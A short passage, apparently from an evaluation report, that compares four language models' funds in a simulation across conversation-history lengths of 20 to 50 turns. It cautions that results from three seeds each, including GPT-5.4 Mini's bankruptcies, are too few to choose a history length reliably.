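The researchers tested four models with conversation histories of 20, 30, 40 and 50 turns. GPT-5.4 did best with 20 turns. The other three did best with 30, and GPT-5.4 Mini's average funds were 123% higher with 30 turns than with 20. These comparisons also use only three seeds each. GPT-5.4 Mini went bankrupt in two of its three original runs, so avoiding bankruptcy in one more run could account for much of its improvement. A developer who used these results to pick the best history length for each model would be choosing partly by luck, and should expect lower funds on new seeds.
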